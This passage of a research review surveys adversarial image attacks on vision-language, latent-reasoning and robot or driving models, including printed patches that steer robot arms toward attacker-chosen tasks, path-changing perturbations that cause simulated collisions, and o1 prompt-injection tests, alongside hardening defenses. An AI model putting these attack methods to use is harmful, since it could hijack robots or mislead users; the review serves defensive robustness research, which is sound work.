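On 88.0% of questions, DeepEyes had stated or implied an answer before it zoomed in, and its final answer was nearly always the same. In such a model, the choice of box has little effect on the answer, so even a correct box can fix few early mistakes. An attack that changes how the model first interprets the whole image will therefore probably change its answer.

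Zhao and colleagues then trained their own model on questions that it could answer better with the right crop than without. After a crop of the wrong region, this model detected the error and zoomed again in 92.4% of cases. Zooming again might help against an attack that moves the box. It would help less if the perturbation made the object look like something else, because each new crop would come from the same altered image.

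How much a crop matters also depends on the question. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) let nine models zoom but returned a black image every time. On V*, the test of finding small details in large images, the models still answered 76% to 87% of questions correctly, compared with 92% to 97% with real crops. The researchers then wrote 300 harder questions, nearly all about a region covering at most 1% of the image. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 56.0% with real crops to 12.0% with black ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from 31.2% to 8.3%. An attacker who could misdirect the crops would therefore do far more damage on questions like these than on V*.

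### Latent reasoning models under attack

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* covers LVR, Monet and SkiLa, three models that reason about images in hidden vectors. All three are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in text and serves as the comparison. The questions were small samples from three benchmarks: 100 from V*, 150 from MMVP (which tests simple visual details) and 100 from MMStar (a broader test).

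The attack used PGD for up to 50 steps, with full access to the model and a perturbation limit of 4/255. It targeted a wrong answer and raised that answer's score at the punctuation mark that ends the question, just before the latent steps begin. It stopped as soon as the model answered wrongly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the attacked figures averaged over three runs.

| Model | V*, clean | V*, attacked | MMVP, clean | MMVP, attacked | MMStar, clean | MMStar, attacked |
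|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (text) | 42.00 | 8.67 | 72.67 | 10.89 | 56.00 | 18.33 |
| LVR | 72.00 | 0.33 | 70.67 | 3.33 | 62.00 | 11.33 |
| Monet | 70.00 | 3.33 | 68.67 | 3.78 | 59.00 | 8.67 |
| SkiLa | 73.00 | 6.33 | 68.67 | 1.78 | 55.00 | 5.00 |

All four models lost most of their correct answers, and the latent models lost more on every test. Any one pattern of random noise of the same size still left the models with 88% to 98% of their correct answers on average.

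An attacker without access to the model's gradients did poorly. In one trial on LVR, a search for a harmful image using only the probabilities of the model's answers reduced accuracy on MMVP from 70.7% to 49.3% after 300 queries.

Images made for one latent model sometimes fooled the others, but how often depended heavily on the test. The next table shows each model's accuracy on images made for another, using only questions that all three had answered correctly on clean images.

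| Images computed on | Model tested | V* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | Monet | 1.59 | 96.05 | 52.50 |
| LVR | SkiLa | 7.94 | 31.58 | 37.50 |
| Monet | LVR | 38.10 | 97.37 | 47.50 |
| Monet | SkiLa | 33.33 | 94.74 | 55.00 |
| SkiLa | LVR | 6.35 | 17.11 | 30.00 |
| SkiLa | Monet | 0.00 | 97.37 | 42.50 |

Monet answered every V* question wrong when given adversarial images made against SkiLa, but such images hardly affected it on MMVP. The paper suggests that image size may partly explain the difference, since V* images average 1,125 by 773 pixels and MMVP images only 224 by 224. A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change. Because all three models were built from the same base model, good transfer between them is little evidence that the attack would transfer to an unrelated model.

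### Do the hidden vectors carry the error?

To find out how the attack reached the answer, the researchers swapped the intermediate reasoning between clean and attacked images. They took the hidden vectors that a model had computed for the attacked image, inserted them while it looked at the clean one, and then did the reverse. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B they swapped the written reasoning. These are the accuracies on MMStar:

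| Image | Reasoning taken from | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (text) | LVR | Monet | SkiLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean image | 56 | 62 | 59 | 55 |
| Clean | Attacked image | 24 | 58 | 59 | 50 |
| Attacked | Attacked image | 18 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Attacked | Clean image | 52 | 13 | 8 | 7 |

For the model that reasons in text, the reasoning affected the answers more than the image did. Text written about the attacked image misled the model even when it was given the clean image. Text written about the clean image restored nearly all of the model's correct answers, though on V* and MMVP it restored only some of them. Part of the text's effect is probably due to copying, since a rationale can state or imply the answer.

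In the latent models, swapping the vectors changed almost nothing. Replacing them with zeros left accuracy on clean V* images unchanged for LVR (72%) and SkiLa (73%), although Monet fell from 70% to 62%. So the perturbation changed the answer directly rather than through the vectors, and the vectors did nothing to correct it. In the same study's text-only models, however, the hidden vectors sometimes strongly affected the answer.

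Li and colleagues had found the same weakness without any attack. The vectors were very similar for different images and questions, and grew more alike with each step. When they set all of Monet's vectors to the same value, accuracy rose by half a point on V* and fell by a point or less on two other tests. They also gave Monet the vectors without the image and asked 30 questions about the region the vectors were supposed to describe. Monet did worse than models guessing from the question alone.

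*CALR* (2026) proposes counting hidden vectors as visual reasoning only if the answer relies on them and they carry the steps from question to answer. LVR, Monet and SkiLa mostly fail the first condition on these tests, so their results are poor evidence of how a model that does reason in hidden vectors would respond to an attack.

### What the comparison with text can show

The V* results may overstate the difference between latent and written reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 42% on V* before the attack, while Li and colleagues measured 76.4% for the same model and test. The attack study halved the width and height of the V* images to save memory, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat, but the latent models scored 70% or more on the same reduced images. The comparison is fairer on MMVP and MMStar, where all four models had similar accuracy before the attack. On MMVP, the text model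 lost 85% of its correct answers and the latent models lost 94% to 97%.

The attack also favours the text model because it targets the model's preference just before reasoning begins. In a latent model that ignores its own vectors, this preference is almost the final answer. A text model still has to write its rationale, which the attack does not control. The paper suggests that a model reasoning in text has more opportunity to correct a wrong initial preference, and the swapping results are compatible with that. But Wang and colleagues' stop-reasoning attack removed much of this kind of protection in older models, and a similar attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B might narrow the difference between the text and latent models.

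The four models share a base, but LVR, Monet and SkiLa were each trained further on different data and with different objectives, any of which could have affected their robustness. Li and colleagues have already built a better control, CapImagine. They replaced the intermediate images in Monet's training data with text descriptions, filtered the data, and trained the same base model on it. CapImagine scored 85.9% on V*, while Monet scored 83.3%, or 79.6% when trained on the same filtered examples. Running the same attacks on CapImagine and the version of Monet trained on the filtered examples would come much closer to isolating the effect of the form of reasoning.

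CapImagine's answers depend on its written reasoning. When the researchers changed that reasoning to point to a wrong answer, its accuracy on V* fell to 22.5%. An image that corrupted the text could do just as much damage, so CapImagine is not necessarily the safer of the two.

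## Robots that reason in words before they act

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that outputs movements for a robot or vehicle. Some write a plan first. If an altered image corrupts the plan, the machine may act on the plan before anyone reads it.

### How a plan becomes a movement

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepThinkVLA, an open model, controls a robot arm in rounds. The model receives two camera images and an instruction, and writes a short text about where the objects are and what to do next. It then outputs ten small movements. Each movement has seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The arm carries out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the model writes a new plan.

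With v for the image vectors and q for the instruction, the model first produces a plan r and then a movement a:

$$r \sim p(r \mid v, q), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid v, q, r)$$

As with a written answer, the image can affect the movement directly or through the text that comes before it.

Misleading a robot has more serious consequences than corrupting a written answer, because a person can check an answer before acting on it but can't undo a movement. It is also harder, because a task takes many rounds and the view changes as the robot's arm moves. The altered image has to keep misleading the model throughout, although the attack can still succeed if the image fails in one round.

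### A printed patch that changes the plan

In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked the plan without changing the user's instruction. They used a printed pattern that an attacker leaves in view of the camera, for example as a tablecloth. The pattern is plainly visible, unlike most of the perturbations described so far, but a person would still recognize every object on the table.

In each attack, the user asks for one task, such as picking up an orange, and the attacker wants the robot to do another in the same scene, such as picking up a Coke can. The researchers first ran the unattacked model on both tasks in 25 arrangements of the objects and recorded its images, plans and movements. With full access to the model, they then used projected gradient descent to find a patch that would make it produce the plan and movements for the Coke can when told to pick up the orange.

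The loss has four terms. The plan term raises the probability of each token in the attacker's plan, and the movement term brings the robot's movements closer to those recorded for the attacker's task. The content term makes the patch resemble an ordinary picture, such as a sports car. The smoothness term penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the pattern survives printing. The simulated tests measured only how well the attack worked, and the disguise was left for the physical tests.

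Of the three models, only InstructVLA plans in words, by writing out the next subtask. GraspVLA outputs the coordinates of a box around the object it will grasp, then a grasp position. MolmoAct outputs depth estimates and a planned path. All three produce their plans as tokens, so the same plan term works for each. The table shows how often, in per cent, the robot completed the attacker's task in simulation.

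| Attack | GraspVLA (box) | MolmoAct (path) | InstructVLA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.32 | 0.97 | 3.39 |
| Movement term only | 0.00 | 9.68 | 6.77 |
| Plan term only | 69.04 | 49.52 | 4.03 |
| Plan and movement terms | 75.84 | 48.06 | 33.71 |
| Both terms, new arrangements of objects | 75.20 | 48.00 | 31.60 |

Corrupting the plan was enough to control GraspVLA and MolmoAct in many trials, but it worked hardly better than random noise on InstructVLA, the model that plans in words. InstructVLA wrote the attacker's subtask, but its movements often became repetitive. Adding the movement term to the attack raised the success rate to 33.71%, so the attack on InstructVLA depended on controlling its movements as well.

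Robots without a written plan can still be vulnerable, even though the movement term alone gave poor results. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes patches that target movements and reduce success on simulated tasks by up to 100%. Making a robot fail is easier than making it complete a different task, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also describes patches that steer a robot towards movements the attacker chooses.

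When the patch took up about 1.9% of the image, MolmoAct mostly did what the user asked. At 2.6%, the robot stayed almost still, and with larger patches it increasingly did what the attacker wanted.

The attacker also needs a good idea of what the user will say. On the task where the attack worked best, rewording "pick orange" (for example, as "grasp the orange") cut the attack's success rate from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA, but only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct. Huang and colleagues also found it hard to make one patch that worked for many instructions when the instructions referred to objects in the scene.

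Patches transferred only partly, even between versions of the same model. A patch computed on one version of MolmoAct succeeded in 48.05% of trials on that version and 18.39% on another. For InstructVLA, the rates were 33.10% and 9.20%. The researchers leave transfer between models with different structures to future work.

Researchers also printed patches on paper and told a real robot running GraspVLA to pick up a carrot, while the patches were designed to make it pick up a knife. With the patch lying uncovered on the table, the attack corrupted at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. With objects standing on the patch, as they would on a tablecloth, the robot picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials. A smoother patch that looked more like an ordinary picture succeeded in 17 of 50. These rates are about half of those in simulation,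 and achieving them requires an attacker who can calibrate the pattern to the camera's position and colours.

### When the plan contradicts the instruction

The attack leaves the robot with an instruction to do one thing and a plan to do another. To find out which one the robot follows, Huang and colleagues had each model write a plan for one instruction, then replaced that instruction with a different one before the model chose its movements. They repeated this in every round.

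GraspVLA completed the task in the plan in 94.20% of trials, the same rate as without interference, and never completed the task in the instruction. Even with the instruction hidden, it succeeded in 92.60% of trials. On MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the plan and the instruction had roughly equal influence. The paper's claim that reasoning "strongly governs" movement therefore holds for only one of the three models.

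GraspVLA may be a special case because it only picks things up. Once it has a box around the right object, the instruction adds no further information. The animal photographs in the 2024 study were similar because the key fact in the rationale was already the answer.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the link between a robot's plan and its movement by editing the plan directly. This is not an image attack, because the camera images are unchanged, and an attacker would need access to the robot's software to do it. But the test shows what might happen if an image attack changed the plan and had no other effect.

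They ran DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks set in the same scene. The model can't tell from the picture alone which task the user wants, so it has to get this from text. The edit replaces each object's name with one picked at random from a fixed list. In the table, success always means completing the original task.

| Instruction | Plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
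| Correct | Written by the model, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Taken from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Giving DeepThinkVLA the correct plan alongside a wrong instruction raised success by 47.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8), with gains on all ten tasks. The model's movements clearly depend on its plan. The researchers had predicted beforehand that a correct plan would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38.0 points below normal. The wrong instruction probably still had some influence, though the method of inserting the plan may account for part of the gap, because it duplicated the markers around the text.

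Giving the robot a wrong plan with a correct instruction lowered its score by 20.8 points. The researchers looked at five of these runs, in which the task was always to turn on the stove. The robot succeeded in the three runs where the edited plan named an object that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket. It failed in the two where the plan named cream cheese, which was on the table. In one of those two, the plan was to turn the knob on the cream cheese, and the robot never touched the stove's knob. Five runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a false plan is more dangerous when the robot can act on it. An attacker who chooses the false object could do more damage than these random swaps did.

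The drop in success also depended on how much the picture revealed about the task. In an earlier round of tests, swapping names in the plan lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks. In most of those sets, the robot needs the text less because the scene or the type of task narrows down what it should do.

### Movements that don't follow the plan

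In other experiments, the robot's actions were less closely connected to its written plan. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to steer DeepThinkVLA towards correct statements while it wrote its plan. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but success on a harder version of the LIBERO tasks hardly changed.

This is consistent with the editing study, because the two studies changed different parts of the plan. According to Karnik and colleagues, the editing study found that DeepThinkVLA's movements respond to object names in the plan but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. An attack on this model would therefore have to change the object's name, and many other false statements might do no harm.

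Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, did respond to the corrections. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and on 300 difficult simulated drives the collision rate fell by 30.4%. In one scene, the model planned to accelerate because the light for going straight was green, even though the car was turning left and the arrow for its lane was yellow. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with a correct version, the model planned to slow down.

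In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered camera images so that the driving model Alpamayo planned a different path but wrote exactly the same rationale. In 52.6% of 154 scenes, the new path led to a collision that the original path had avoided. They had full access to the model and calculated the collisions from recorded traffic rather than letting the model drive.

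They explain this by noting that the model computes both the text and the path from the same hidden vectors, and that many different vectors produce the same words. Even without an attack, the text does not fully determine the path. Of 1,181 clips, 36.9% had a rationale that also appeared in a clip with the opposite outcome, where one car stopped and the other did not.

The same study changed InstructVLA's movements while leaving its text identical in 85.0% of examples. TRAP's plan term had changed this model's text without gaining control of its movements. So an attacker can't rely on changing InstructVLA's plan to control its movements, and an attack can change the movements even when the plan stays correct.

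Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) also found that changes in Alpamayo's reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in its path. Their attack in *ReasonBreak* (unrelated to the photo-protection method of the same name) corrupts the text given to the model, so it falls outside this report's threat model.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning strongly influences a decision when the model has to produce the reasoning before the decision, and that adding written reasoning can make stronger models perform worse.

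### Three models with three kinds of reasoning

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compared three models to try to find out whether a robot that reasons is harder to fool than one that doesn't, which none of the experiments above shows. OpenVLA-OFT turns images into movements without reasoning. DeepThinkVLA writes a plan. RD-VLA reasons in hidden vectors, which it passes through the same layers 12 times before it outputs a movement.

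The table gives success rates in per cent over 600 simulated runs per condition. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps and full access to the model. The single-step FGSM attack on RD-VLA used images computed on DeepThinkVLA, which probably makes RD-VLA look more robust than it is.

| Images | OpenVLA-OFT (none) | DeepThinkVLA (written) | RD-VLA (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
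| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 83.5 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| PGD-10, ε = 4/255 | 35.2 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| PGD-10, ε = 8/255 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |

RD-VLA did by far the worst under random noise and under PGD-10. The noise result matters because a poor camera could cause similar errors without an attacker. OpenVLA-OFT did better than DeepThinkVLA under FGSM but much worse under PGD-10, and the difference between them under random noise could be due to chance.

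The researchers attribute RD-VLA's weakness to the vision encoder and to the state in which the model's loop settles. They had first suspected that the loop magnified the disturbance a little on each pass. From the noise results, they estimated a factor of 1.192 per pass, or about 8.2 over 12 passes. Going from 8 passes to 12 should then have roughly doubled the effect on the movements (1.192⁴ ≈ 2.0). Under PGD-10 the effect rose by only 0.5%, so they concluded that the weakness does not build up with each pass.

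This test may not have been able to detect a build-up. Doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 also barely changed the average error in RD-VLA's movements, which was 1.51 and 1.54 respectively. The attack seems to have already had its full effect at the smaller budget. If so, the error would have stayed the same whether or not each extra pass magnified the disturbance. Repeating the test with a much weaker perturbation would help settle the question.

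Comparing these three models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size, training and how they turn vectors into movements. OpenVLA-OFT has about 7 billion parameters, DeepThinkVLA 3 billion and RD-VLA 0.5 billion. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that, with one model of each kind, their results apply to these models and not to the kinds of reasoning in general. They do offer some evidence against other explanations. For example, RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT are built on the same family of vision-language models, and vulnerability to noise did not simply increase or decrease with size. But these checks don't rule out differences in training, or several causes acting together.

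DeepThinkVLA's lead under PGD-10 has another possible explanation. The researchers kept the model's original plan fixed while computing the FGSM images, then let the model write a new plan for the finished image. If they did the same for PGD-10, the attack used an outdated plan, much like the outdated rationales in Wang and colleagues' experiments. An attack that updated the plan, or targeted it directly as TRAP does, might lower the 49.8%.

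The best evidence on the effect of written reasoning comes from comparing one model with and without it. On clean images, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 93.0% of runs when it wrote a plan and 92.7% when the plan was left empty. Under random noise the rates were 92.7% and 91.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plan therefore doesn't explain why this model's success rate falls so little under noise. The same comparison under PGD-10 would be more informative about attacks, but the researchers did not report it.

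By contrast, when the researchers made DeepThinkVLA's plans false by swapping the names of objects, its success rate across all four sets of tasks fell to 87.0%. Writing a plan brought no measurable benefit on these tasks and gave an attacker something to corrupt. But the model already succeeds on nearly all of them, so a plan could improve its results only a little.

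## Whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool

In a January 2025 study, OpenAI varied how long models in its o1 family reasoned while under attack. Longer reasoning made many text attacks fail almost completely, but it helped much less against adversarial images.

### The same test with text and with images

Zaremba and colleagues attacked o1-preview and o1-mini by inserting adversarial text into the prompt. They tried long lists of misleading examples, an automated attacker that could revise its text up to 25 times, and web pages with planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". In most tests, attacks with the same amount of effort behind them succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and the success rate fell towards zero. The main exceptions were requests for harmful information, where it was often unclear what the model's rules allowed.

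The image tests used a version of o1 that accepts images and a dataset called Attack-Bard. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the attack in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* to test Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The dataset contains 200 photographs like those in ImageNet, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 out of 255. Dong and colleagues optimized the changes on open models, so the attack had to transfer to Bard. They report that their best attack made Bard misdescribe 22% of the images, compared with none when the images were unaltered. The attack also fooled GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, 45% of the time and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot 86% of the time.

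o1 had to name the object in each picture from a list of labels, and any wrong label counted as a success for the attack. Zaremba and colleagues published the results only as plots, so these figures are approximate.

| Images | Accuracy from little reasoning to much |
|---|---|
| Attack-Bard, clean copies | 88% to 93% |
| ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong) | 72% to 80% |
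| Attack-Bard, attacked copies | 54% to 60% |

Zaremba and colleagues conclude that more reasoning "consistently improves model robustness" on the attacked images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, by McDonald, Lei and colleagues, calls the same curve a plateau, with the attack's success rate falling only from 46% to 39%. Both descriptions fit the plot, since accuracy rose but stayed far below accuracy on clean images.

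At the low end of the ranges, o1 was about 34 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and at the high end about 33 points less accurate. Reasoning made the model slightly better at naming objects in general but barely narrowed the gap caused by the attack. More reasoning removed about two-fifths of the errors on clean images (from 12% to 7%) but only about one-eighth of those on attacked images (from 46% to 40%).

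o1 also mislabelled at least 7% of the clean copies, so an attack success rate of zero, which McDonald and colleagues treat as the goal, was never realistic here. Six points on 200 images is only 12 images. These were also the only experiments in the OpenAI study that used special prompting to focus the model on robustness. The paper doesn't give the wording, and other prompts might produce a different curve.

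### Why inserted text may be easier to resist

Zaremba and colleagues write that to resist an attack, a model must separate its input into parts (such as instructions and untrusted data), know the relevant rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. They argue that more reasoning helps a model apply the rules, but their experiments don't address the other abilities.

In the arithmetic tests, the attacker's text was easy to separate from the problem, because the prompt marked that text as something to ignore and left the problem intact. In one published chain of thought, the model identifies the repeated demands for the answer 42 in the marked text, restates the instruction to ignore that text, and multiplies 66 by 53 correctly.

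The photograph and the adversarial perturbation reach the language model as a single set of vectors, with no section marked as the perturbation for the model to ignore. If an altered picture of a bird produced exactly the same vectors as a picture of a swimmer, the model would respond to both in the same way, no matter how long it reasoned. Real attacks usually leave some information about the bird in the vectors, and reasoning can help only by making better use of that information.

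The text attack closest to an image attack used "soft tokens", which are arbitrary vectors that the attacker optimizes with gradients and puts in place of words. More reasoning helped against these in nearly all the arithmetic tasks, although an attacker with enough soft tokens still often succeeded. But the arithmetic question was in ordinary words outside the attacker's section, whereas in an image attack, the attacker changes the same vectors that contain the evidence needed for the answer.

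### A hypothesis about when reasoning helps

McDonald and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose that extra computation at answering time, such as longer reasoning, protects a model more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH).

Suppose a model has a rule to ignore small, noise-like changes to an image. A model that has never seen attacked images may understand too little of one to apply the rule. If adversarial training has taught it to recognize a ball in attacked images, it can apply the rule and reason further from what it recognizes.

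The hypothesis predicts that hardened models resist attacks better and also gain more from the same amount of extra computation. To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA: the original, FARE-LLaVA with a lightly hardened encoder, and Delta2-LLaVA, which had adversarial training at every stage.

### How a hardened encoder is trained

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, created the FARE encoder by continuing to train CLIP, the encoder that LLaVA uses. Write φ for the encoder in training and φ_org for a frozen copy of the original. For each clean image x, the loss is

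$$L(x) = \max_{|z-x| \le \varepsilon} \left\lVert \varphi(z) - \varphi_{org}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first uses projected gradient descent to search for the altered image z whose vector lies furthest from the original vector for x. The second adjusts the encoder's weights to move the vector for z back toward the original.

For example, suppose vectors had only two numbers and the original encoder gave a photograph of a dog the vector (1.0, 0.2). The search finds an altered copy that the encoder maps to (0.1, 0.9), a squared distance of 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30. After some training, the encoder might map the same copy to (0.9, 0.3), which reduces the squared distance to 0.02. Other altered copies may now be farther from the original vector than this one, so the search has to start again.

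This method needs no labels. The vectors for clean images stay close to the original ones, so the hardened encoder can replace CLIP in LLaVA without retraining the language model. The training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked images to ImageNet's labels. This distorts the vectors more, so LLaVA loses more accuracy on clean images.

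In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) hardened the model far more thoroughly. They trained a CLIP encoder from scratch on web images and captions, altering the images throughout training so that their vectors matched the wrong captions. They then trained LLaVA with this encoder to answer questions about images altered to make the model predict the wrong next word. When they tried this second stage with an ordinary encoder, the model stopped working altogether.

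They measured accuracy on VQAv2, a test of short questions about photographs. All attacks had full access to the model.

| Model | Clean | Attacked, ε = 4 | Attacked, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original encoder | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE encoder | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| LLaVA with the encoder trained from scratch | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Delta2-LLaVA (both stages) | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

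Malik (2026) also found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that large-scale adversarial training on images and text together is the critical factor in making a hardened encoder work well inside a multimodal model.

Hardening also makes it much more difficult to dictate a model's words. Zeyu Wang and colleagues tried to force each model to write six chosen sentences, using ten images per sentence. With a budget of 4, the attack always worked on the original LLaVA and never on the hardened models. With a budget of 16, it worked in 65.0% of attempts with the FARE encoder and in 3.3% on Delta2-LLaVA. An attacker who wanted to dictate the model's rationale word by word would have the same difficulty.

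Only some versions achieve these gains at the "little-to-no cost" on clean images that the paper claims. Compared with an original LLaVA at the same image resolution, the version with only its encoder hardened scores 0.7 points lower on VQAv2 and 1.0 lower on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. The most robust Delta2-LLaVA, which McDonald and colleagues used, scores 7.2 points lower on both.

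### Repeating an instruction

In one set of tests, McDonald and colleagues increased computation by lengthening the prompt. They showed a model a photograph of a red football on grass and asked for the football's shape in one word. In the prompt, they told the model to trust the accompanying text if it conflicted with the image, then stated K times that a round soccer ball sat in the grass. When K was 0, they left out both the instruction and the statement.

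The attacker had full access to the model and altered the image to make the model answer "Cube". The researchers counted how many steps of projected gradient descent this took, up to 100. They repeated the test with four images, attacking the object's shape, colour and texture in each. The table gives the average number of steps, so a higher number means a more robust model.

| Model | Budget | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
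|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |

With a budget of 16, the attack on Delta2-LLaVA never succeeded within 100 steps. The results follow the predicted order, with the number of steps rising by a factor of 2.5 for the most hardened model and 1.2 for LLaVA. FARE-LLaVA gained more at the smaller budget, which is closer to the 2 out of 255 used in its training, but that gain is uncertain because the standard errors are about seven steps.

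To check whether a longer prompt alone was enough, McDonald and colleagues replaced the statement with random tokens in one test. The number of steps for Delta2-LLaVA was 15.5, 27.5, 37.5, 18.0, 26.0 and 27.5 as K rose from 0 to 5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from length alone, but the meaningful statement gave a larger and steadier gain.

In this test, the model writes one word and the added text gives it the right answer, so it doesn't have to reason in the usual sense or work anything out from the picture. Most of the gain for Delta2-LLaVA came from giving the rule and the answer once. Four more repetitions added 12.4 steps, which could be chance given standard errors of eight to ten. The test measures how well a model can follow an instruction to trust text over an attacked image, an ability that may be necessary for reasoning to help.

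A higher step count also means only that the attack took longer, and going from 25 steps to 63 is little extra work for an attacker. The change in the successful images matters more. To fool the original LLaVA, the attack added what looked like noise and left the ball round. To fool Delta2-LLaVA, it had to make the ball look like a cube, and the cube was more convincing when the prompt included the statement. If a person would also see a cube, the image is no longer adversarial in the usual sense.

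In a separate test, researchers combined a perturbation with a readable insult printed on a photograph of baseball players, to try to make the models repeat the insult. Telling Delta2-LLaVA to describe only the non-text parts of the image made it much harder to attack, but only when the researchers also wrote the start of a correct description for it. The instruction didn't help any of the models when they had to write their own descriptions.

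### Chain of thought on Attack-Bard

McDonald and colleagues also tested ordinary chain of thought on the Attack-Bard images. Each model picked a label either directly or after describing the image. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so accuracy isn't comparable between the two groups.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, chain of thought | Attacked, direct | Attacked, chain of thought | p-value for attacked images |
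|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 0.042 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 0.0046 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 0.0045 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 0.013 |

The paper concludes that chain of thought helps on attacked images only if the model has been hardened. That conclusion depends on requiring a p-value below 0.01 to count a result as a benefit. At the more common threshold of 0.05, LLaVA and Qwen would also count as benefiting, and only Llama would not. A strict threshold is reasonable for a study that runs ten such tests, but a result that misses it doesn't show that there was no benefit.

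Testing the hypothesis that hardened models gain more than others requires comparing the models' gains. On attacked images, LLaVA gained 6.5 points, FARE-LLaVA 9.5 and Delta2-LLaVA 11.0. The p-values imply that each gain has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could easily explain the differences between the three models.

Support for the hypothesis also depends on how improvement is measured. All three LLaVA models increased their number of correct answers by about the same proportion (17% to 18%), and Qwen increased its number by 38%. LLaVA removed 10% of the errors it could have fixed, FARE-LLaVA 22% and Delta2-LLaVA 29%. The results seem to support the hypothesis much more strongly when measured by errors removed than by correct answers gained, and the paper gives no reason to prefer either measure.

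Another problem with the Delta2-LLaVA results is that the attack had no measurable effect on the model's direct accuracy, which was 62.0% on both clean and attacked images. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 11.0 points on attacked images and 10.5 points on clean ones, so the gain on attacked images isn't evidence of a defense against the attack. FARE-LLaVA is a somewhat better test, because the attack lowered its direct accuracy by 5.5 points. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 9.5 points on both clean and attacked images, so the 5.5-point gap remained.

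On the original LLaVA, the attack lowered accuracy by 31.5 points without reasoning and 37.5 points with it. Reasoning raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but more on the clean ones. The result for o1 was similar, with accuracy on attacked images also remaining below accuracy on clean ones.

Hardening LLaVA by replacing its encoder with the FARE encoder raised direct accuracy on attacked images by 18.0 points, nearly three times as much as chain of thought did. But with chain of thought on clean images, the hardened models FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA scored 11.0 and 9.5 points lower than LLaVA. Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often a model will receive attacked images.

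### A hardened reasoning model

The LLaVA models predate reasoning models, so McDonald and colleagues also hardened the encoder of InternVL 3.5, an open 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason through reinforcement learning. They used the same method as for FARE, with an added term to preserve performance on clean images. They then fixed the number of tokens the model used to reason before it had to answer, and ran each test 30 times on the 200 images.

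Reasoning for thousands of tokens considerably improved the hardened model's accuracy on attacked images but barely improved the original model's. In one example, the attacked image showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. Over 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, described it as absent and gave a wrong answer.

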